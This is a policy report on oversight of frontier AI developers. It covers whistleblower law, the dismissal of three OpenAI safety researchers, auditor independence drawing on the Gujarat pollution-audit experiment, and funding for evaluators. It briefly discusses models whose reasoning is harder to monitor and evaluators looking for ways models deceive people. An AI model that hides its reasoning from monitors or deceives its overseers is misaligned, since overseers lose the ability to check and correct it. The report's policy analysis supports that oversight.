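The words "failure to appropriately respond" could let the developer point to any response, however weak, and argue that the bill did not protect the researcher. Gitau and colleagues want to delete those words. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, since the federal protection would otherwise not extend to someone who reported a violation of SB 53.

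### Telling an evaluator, a journalist or a campaigner

None of these laws gives an employee a general right to inform an outside evaluator. The table compares them, assuming the employee meets each law's other conditions.

| Question | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks | Only if it defeats the purpose of the rules | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
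| Can the employee tell an evaluator? | Not explicitly protected | Only if the company has chosen it to run its reporting channel, or as a public disclosure | Not explicitly protected |
| Can the employee tell a journalist? | Not explicitly protected | Yes, if the conditions for going public are met | Not explicitly protected |
| Can the employee tell a civil society group? | Not explicitly protected | Yes, if the conditions for going public are met | Not explicitly protected |

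Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects an evaluator's own staff if a developer retaliates against them. A METR researcher, for example, might discover that a developer had reported its test results selectively, but the researcher works for METR and not for the developer.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. William Saunders, a former safety researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who refused would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not reveal the agreement.

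After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit documents, released most former employees from it, and promised not to cancel vested equity. In June, Saunders and 12 others published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

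Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements broke federal law. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says no resulting action has become public. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that prohibits retaliation. SB 53 has since banned contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it does not mention threats to take back their equity.

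Current OpenAI staff could criticise the company too. Before his dismissal in 2026, Tomek Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so, as Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Wang, a co-author, later helped popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

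The fullest account of the events before their dismissal is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid models whose reasoning is harder to read. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before showing him the proposal.

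Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak warned that METR would not get enough access. An OpenAI vice president wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders.

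On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, around the start of October, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

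Each describes a different explanation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because of how he communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express (2026).
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).
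- Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere. They also wanted written rules on working with outside organisations, because their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed.

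OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said "a significant breach of trust" had occurred beyond the events described in their letter, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

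The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has good reason to investigate a leak about an unreleased design, and disappearing messages make that harder. But Korbak calls them a basic security practice, and OpenAI says that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also has not fully explained Wang's case. It told the Journal that it had no problem with her access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what it thought she had done wrong.

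OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or identified the source of the leak. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. METR declined to comment on the dismissals but later hired Greenblatt. No lawsuit or official complaint by the three has become public.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. But according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

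### How the laws apply to the dismissals

Balesni, Korbak and Wang could each plausibly claim to be covered employees under SB 53 because of their safety work. Balesni has the best argument that he made a protected disclosure, since he warned a senior executive about models that people could not monitor. But he would have to show that he was reporting a specific and substantial danger, and a proposal about future designs may be too general for that. Korbak's complaint about METR's access would also need a link to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Wang's public campaigning is unlikely to qualify, because it expressed a view about the whole industry.

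Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt are not on SB 53's list of protected disclosures. But if a court accepted that a protected internal warning contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it had a separate reason strong enough to justify the same decision, and an unexplained "breach of trust" would no longer be enough.

The EU directive would make the connection easier to prove for someone it covered, but Balesni would first have to link his warning to a breach of the AI Act. His conversations with Greenblatt would still fall outside the official channels. Under the federal bill, his internal warning might qualify as a report of a substantial danger, but OpenAI could argue that its research on monitoring was an appropriate response. The bill would not explicitly protect contact with METR either.

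### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was a researcher at Anthropic when METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in late August. Days later, he resigned and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He later testified about the dangers. His warning attracted lawmakers' attention, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed pacing soon afterwards.

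Resigning allowed Coxon to speak without fear of dismissal, but it did not give him a right to publish Anthropic's confidential information, and SB 53 would not have explicitly protected him if he had. His warning mattered partly because it was about researchers' general beliefs, which he could describe without revealing a secret design. Someone whose evidence is internal documents has a harder choice, and an evaluator loses a source when that person leaves.

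### What would make contact safe

An evaluator agreement could remove much of the uncertainty. It should:

- let any employee with relevant knowledge approach the evaluator without first telling a manager
- name the approved channels, including at least one that the developer cannot monitor
- list the information employees may not share and allow everything else that is relevant to the assessment
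- stop the evaluator from identifying a source to the developer without permission, except where the law requires it
- require written reasons for disciplining an employee over such contact, with review by someone outside the managers' chain of command.

Contracts alone are not enough, because the employee is not a party to the evaluator's agreement and may be unable to enforce it. A statute should add approved evaluators to the list of people employees can inform, and should also protect contractors and evaluators' staff. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

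The proposal would create a presumption of retaliation when a company acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. If Balesni's August warning qualified, OpenAI would have had to rebut that presumption. The proposal would also strengthen the deterrent by allowing fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with $10,000 under California's current rules.

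Developers still have a legitimate interest in secrecy. An employee could sell a design to a competitor and claim to be concerned about safety, or disclose details that help someone steal a model. A law should therefore protect only disclosures reasonably necessary to show the danger, and evaluators should keep what they receive confidential. These rules would make an evaluator a safer recipient than a journalist and give employees an alternative to leaking.

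Model architecture, which Anthropic's staff may not share with METR, is the hardest exception because it was what worried Balesni at OpenAI. An employee with a similar concern should be able to take the technical details to a regulator who can keep them secret. In California, covered employees can already go to the Attorney General, and their reports are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General could then ask an evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, whether the design makes the model too difficult to monitor.

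## Selecting, accrediting and checking auditors

In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to leave out bad news. Evaluators of AI models feel this pressure even when they work for free, as METR does at Anthropic, because they need the developer's permission to return. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

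### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change this arrangement comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The formal rules appeared strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

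But plants could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, while the measurements and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a formal review.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

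1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

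Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old rules. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what plants emitted in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

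Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, because the regulator kept its harshest ones for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or power of about a tenth of the plants.

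Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than better auditors. The result is encouraging for frontier AI, which has few qualified evaluators and cannot quickly train more.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors who weren't back-checked could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and auditors who weren't assigned to plants could still attract clients with a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own. Some false reporting continued. Plants under both systems also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution filters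 for the day.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this arrangement affects ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the agency's business. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

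Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the same mistake could happen with AI audits.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put company auditors under a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. But the client still pays the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined to require it. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Legislators have found it easier to supervise auditors than to stop clients from choosing them, and the new AI laws follow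 the same pattern.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Under one of them, SB 813, the state can designate private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it, according to the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

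A verification organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature, but it need not report what it found at any developer. Developers do not have to hire a verification organisation. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, evidence that it went through an audit under the state's standards is relevant but does not decide the case.

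Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered developers more legal protection. The first version would have given them civil immunity for harms caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that another draft would have made courts presume the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators also dropped a plan for a new commission to set the standards.

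The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- An auditor may not have an interest that would impair its independence, or audit a system that it helped to build.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier draft banned taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.
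- Staff who worked on the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months may not take part.
- The report must list deficiencies, possible remedies and anything the auditor could not see.

The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. But to register, an auditor needs to provide little proof of competence beyond a description of its services, credentials and procedures. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the act does not require anyone to pass it on. Even so, the agency estimated in 2025 that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

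Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, and SB 53 does not either, but that could change. Newsom also appointed a group of experts to advise on whether the most powerful developers should have to host embedded evaluators and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. The group is due to report in November 2026.

### Illinois, Europe and Washington

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires a yearly outside audit from 2028. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can redact the report before the state sees it.

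Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already passed assessment. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

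The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the market for evaluators grow. The European think tank interface compares relying on internal assessments to letting developers write and grade their own tests. It points out that the EU requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms.

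In the White House Accord of September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the Accord. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

Congress could require outside checks nationwide. The Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a committee vote on it in September. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the federal government test models itself.

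| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Who accredits it | What it checks | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The Government Operations Agency | Risks of an AI system or model | The developer; no duty to tell the state | Nothing automatic; the audit can be evidence in court |
| AB 1405 (California) | The developer | Nobody; the auditor must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer | Nothing automatic |
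| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | The act sets independence rules | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | The developer, and the state after redactions | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Nobody; the developer applies the code's criteria | Each systemic risk of a model, with two exceptions | The developer and the AI Office | The developer must take it into account; the AI Office can investigate |
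| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | No private auditor | Not needed | Advanced models | The federal government | Would depend on the testing programme |

### Four designs

California, Illinois and the EU code all let developers choose their own auditors. A register with independence rules is simple to run and can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the client. However, the old system in Gujarat had certified auditors, rotation and the threat of removal, and auditors still falsified results on a large scale. California's register doesn't require rotation and has a weaker test of competence than Gujarat's system had.

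A second design has private verifiers compete for developers' business. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The proposal is linked to SB 813 through Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists Fathom as the bill's source in its analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

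Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several private bodies could try different methods. He also proposes overseeing the whole company instead of one model at a time, because developers update their models almost every week. Overseeing the whole company is sound whoever does it. But legal protection makes a certificate more valuable, so a developer gains more from finding a lenient verifier. Ball includes safeguards against verifiers competing to be lenient. The Gujarat results suggest that these safeguards would need to include independent checks on the verifiers' work, because the threat of losing a licence was not enough there.

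The government could also employ the examiners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, starts this way because the group sees no healthy market of private verifiers. Its examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets a federal minimum. Private verifiers could later help with the first check, but the government would always do the second itself. Government examiners don't need the developer's goodwill to keep their jobs, though they may still hope to work for the developer one day. A government that relies on a company's models, as the Pentagon relies on xAI's, may also be reluctant to hear about problems with them.

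Assignment by a regulator comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes a form of it in its last phase, when the developer chooses one verifier for each type of risk and the government assigns another. A marked difference between the two reports triggers a review. This is a clever way to check the developer's choice, but it needs many auditors. The blueprint covers five types of risk, so five developers would need 50 assessments in each cycle (5 developers × 5 risks × 2 verifiers).

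### What carries over from Gujarat

A regulator can take the choice of auditor away from the developer even with only four or five qualified evaluators, and this is the simplest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Drawing lots would add less than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year. If only two organisations can judge biological risks, a developer can try to win over both before the draw. The regulator would do better to match evaluators to risks, appoint them for a fixed term, and let the developer object only to a conflict of interest or a security problem.

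In such a small market, developers also have other ways to reward an evaluator. For example, an evaluator auditing a developer for the state may want early access to that developer's next model for its own research. Evaluators should have to disclose such dealings, and the regulator should be able to refuse an appointment if the dealings are too important to the evaluator.

A flat fee from a central fund would also work in AI. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. The cap would have to be high, because a verifier whose only income is fees from two developers gets at least half of it from one of them.

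Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment. No instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest evaluators may disagree. But a second auditor can still check much of an AI audit, such as whether the developer ran a promised test, whether it reported an incident on time and what score the model got.

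Back-checks would have to sample findings within each audit. A state that has five developers and back-checks 20% of their yearly audits repeats only one audit a year. If each finding instead has a 20% chance of a back-check and an auditor has falsified ten findings, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The developer would have to keep the records and the tested version of the model, since the version in use a month later may behave differently.

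The person doing the back-check also needs to see what the auditor saw. This is a weakness in Illinois, where the auditor reads unredacted documents but the state does not. The EU is better placed, because the AI Office can evaluate a model itself with the same access as the developer's staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported this access when the rules were in draft, because evaluators who can only send a model questions miss some systemic risks.

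Paying evaluators for accuracy carries over least well to frontier AI. It could reward them for running tests that others can reproduce. But if it also covered matters of judgement, evaluators could earn more by predicting what the checker would think than by reporting an unusual danger.

Finally, the plants responded to better reports because the regulator was already willing to punish plants. An honest audit of a frontier developer would have less effect where the largest penalty is $3 million.

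### The case against compulsory audits

Critics of compulsory audits doubt that requiring them by law makes them thorough. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test models mainly to reassure the public, and says strong legal requirements can prevent this.

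The critics can point to New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* finds that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group also warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks, or could protect AI companies more than the public if a company used a clean audit as a defence in court.

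An auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI takes detailed standards, reasons for developers to follow them and evidence that they do. An audit supplies only the evidence. In Illinois, the standard is largely the developer's own framework, so a company that makes vague promises can pass more easily than one that makes strict ones.

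Compulsory audits could also take scarce evaluators away from research. An expert might spend months confirming that a company filed its paperwork instead of looking for new ways a model could deceive people. Accountants and ordinary compliance auditors could do much of this routine checking, and AB 1405 already allows licensed accountants to follow their own professional standards.

These are good reasons to limit what an audit must cover and to set minimum standards for frameworks before relying on audits. They are weaker reasons to leave audits voluntary, because the developers that most need an audit could then refuse one. In Gujarat, audits were compulsory under both the old and the new rules. The old system produced reports that nobody trusted, which supports the critics up to a point, but reports from plants under the new rules were far more accurate.

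Illinois has until January 2028 to avoid repeating the first result. It could appoint the auditor itself from a list of qualified organisations, and give a few state examiners access to the unredacted documents so they can repeat part of the audit.

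## Paying for independent oversight

An auditor appointed by the state still needs someone to pay for its work, as do evaluators, raters and civil society groups that have no public funding. These organizations currently rely on donations, free use of developers' models, fees from developers and venture capital.

### What third parties live on now

METR relies mainly on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In October 2024, METR announced a grant of about $17 million (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). That is more than its contributions for the year, so donors probably spread large commitments over several years, and the $71 million may not be income for a single year.

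METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that free access to models gives METR a conflicting incentive. METR still uses "significant free tokens" (the units of text that developers charge for). A developer could stop supplying them after a harsh report, and METR would then have to pay to test that developer's models.

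METR refuses company money, but critics still doubt its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and others object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of METR's main funders are also connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has given substantial money to AI risk research.

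A non-profit can also depend on a single donor. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and builds tests for models, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. In Epoch AI's *Funders*, donations since 2022 with public amounts total about $50 million, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also does contract work for developers, including a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project. It holds part of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it more money if the industry booms but also a stake in the companies it studies.

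Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Venture capital lets an evaluator hire quickly without asking a developer for money. But investors expect a return, and the obvious customers are companies that build AI models or sell products based on them.

| Body | Main income | Latest figure | Who could put pressure on it |
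|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Large donors, and developers that supply free tokens |
| Epoch AI | Donations and contract work | $22.7 million grant in October 2026 | Its main donor, and developers that hire it |
| Vals AI | Venture capital | $40 million funding round | Investors and customers |
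| Faculty, for its work at Anthropic | Payment from Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic |

These sums are small beside what developers can spend. Anthropic's expected investment alone averages $200 million a year, and the $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire is about 70 times what METR raised. Evaluators also compete with developers for staff, and money does not fully solve that problem. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its donations, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

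### Fees from developers

Direct fees are the quickest way to pay for more evaluators. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, free use of its models or both, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. The sample contract terms OpenAI published that year required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research.

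An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the findings still fears losing the client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described this fear to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

Anthropic pays Faculty directly, saying the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has also run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. This gives Accenture another reason to keep Anthropic happy, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators rule out significant business of this kind. Moving Faculty's fee to a pooled fund would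 therefore remove only part of the conflict of interest.

### Repaying groups that intervene

Intervenor compensation repays a public interest group's costs if the group contributed to a regulator's decision. *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* treats it as one way to offset the advantage that organised companies have over scattered consumers. California uses it for utilities and insurance.

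The California Public Utilities Commission requires a group seeking compensation to represent utility customers and show that covering its own costs would cause significant financial hardship. A membership group can meet the hardship test by showing that each member's financial interest is small compared with the cost of taking part. The group must also make a "substantial contribution", meaning the commission adopted at least part of its factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations.

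In a hypothetical case, an electricity company asks to spend $500 million on new equipment, and a consumer group thinks $50 million of it is unnecessary.

1. Within 30 days of the first procedural conference, the group files a notice of intent to claim compensation. It describes its planned work, estimates the cost and explains why it needs help.
2. An administrative law judge makes a preliminary ruling on whether the group is eligible.
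3. The group requests the company's data, hires an engineer and submits evidence. The commission agrees with the group and cuts the $50 million.
4. Within 60 days of the decision, the group files its claim. It asks for 300 hours of a lawyer's time at $500, 100 hours of the engineer's time at $300, and $5,000 in expenses, a total of $185,000.
5. The company can object. The commission finds that 60 of the lawyer's hours repeated work by the state's own consumer advocate, so it deducts $30,000 and awards $155,000.
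6. The company pays the group within 30 days, then recovers the money from customers through its rates. With five million customers, the cost is about three cents each.

The commission bases hourly rates on what people with similar training and experience earn. The law caps the rate at what the commission or the utility pays for comparable services, whichever is higher. Experienced lawyers can receive several hundred dollars an hour, and awards total millions of dollars a year. The group still has to cover its own expenses until the money arrives. The commission is supposed to decide a claim within 75 days, but California's State Auditor found in 2013 that it often took longer.

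The insurance programme under Proposition 103 works similarly, but its test for a substantial contribution is easier to meet. A group passes if it gives the insurance commissioner relevant and credible information that nobody else emphasised, even if the commissioner never holds a hearing. Once found eligible, a group stays eligible for two years, and the insurer that applied for the new rate pays the award.

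Critics of the insurance programme say that paying by the hour encourages groups to prolong cases and duplicate the work of state staff. Insurers also complain that interventions delay rate increases they need to keep selling policies. Consumer groups reply that their challenges save policyholders far more than the awards cost. This is hard to settle because nobody knows what rate the regulator would have approved without the challenge. The state can deal with padded bills by refusing to pay for hours that added nothing, as in the example. A cap on each award would limit costs further, but a company would then know how much work it needs to create to exhaust its opponent's funds.

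### Levies on the industry

A levy collects money from a whole industry under rules set by law. It can pay for work that no company wants, much as Gujarat's central fund paid auditors whom the plants had not chosen. Three existing schemes show the main design choices:

| Scheme | Who pays | How the bill is divided | Cap | Who controls the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory fee under the EU's Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | By average number of monthly users in the EU | 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year | The European Commission |
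| Fee for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American auditors | Mainly companies listed on stock markets | By market value, with an exemption for small companies | No fixed percentage | The board, with a budget that the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve |
| Drug user fees in the United States | Drug manufacturers | A fee for each application, plus yearly fees for approved drugs | Congress sets the formula for total revenue | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

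The European Commission sets its fee by estimating what supervision will cost and dividing the total among the companies. It charged about €45 million for 2023 and €58 million for 2024. Each company's fee is capped according to its profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the others have to cover its share. This would work poorly for frontier AI, since a developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss because of what it spends on computing power.

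Companies can also challenge the details of a levy in court. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court found that the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act, though it gave the Commission up to a year to fix this. An AI law should therefore define the levy's base in its own text.

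The PCAOB's fee raises much more money. The board had a budget of about $400 million for 2025. Listed companies pay most of it, and a company cannot reduce its fee by choosing a lenient auditor. But secure funding did not guarantee the board's survival. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate dropped that part of the bill.

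All three schemes fund public oversight bodies, not outside groups. An AI levy could fund a regulator generously and give nothing to METR or a consumer organisation, unless the law reserved part of the money for third parties.

### How user fees create dependence

A company can still influence its overseer when it pays through the state. Drug companies pay fees to the American FDA, and in return the FDA accepts targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. A frontier developer would have good reason to want a similar bargain, in which it pays a levy and the overseer promises to finish every safety assessment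 within, say, 30 days.

Dependence is worse when companies can choose which overseer receives their fees. American banks could once do this by changing their type of charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. That office got its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for being lenient. Congress later abolished it. Verification organisations under California's SB 813 could face the same pressure to be lenient.

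A levy based on revenue creates a weaker version of the problem. If an overseer delays a product that would have brought in 10% of the industry's revenue, its own income is 10% lower than it would have been. The Digital Services Act and PCAOB schemes avoid this by setting the budget first and then dividing the cost among the companies they charge.

### What a levy on one developer would raise

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that this revenue was approaching $70 billion.

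The cost of an evaluator depends mostly on pay. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. That comes to as much as $370,000. The table is based on an assumed cost of $500,000 a year per evaluator, including benefits, secure equipment and support staff, and is not a forecast.

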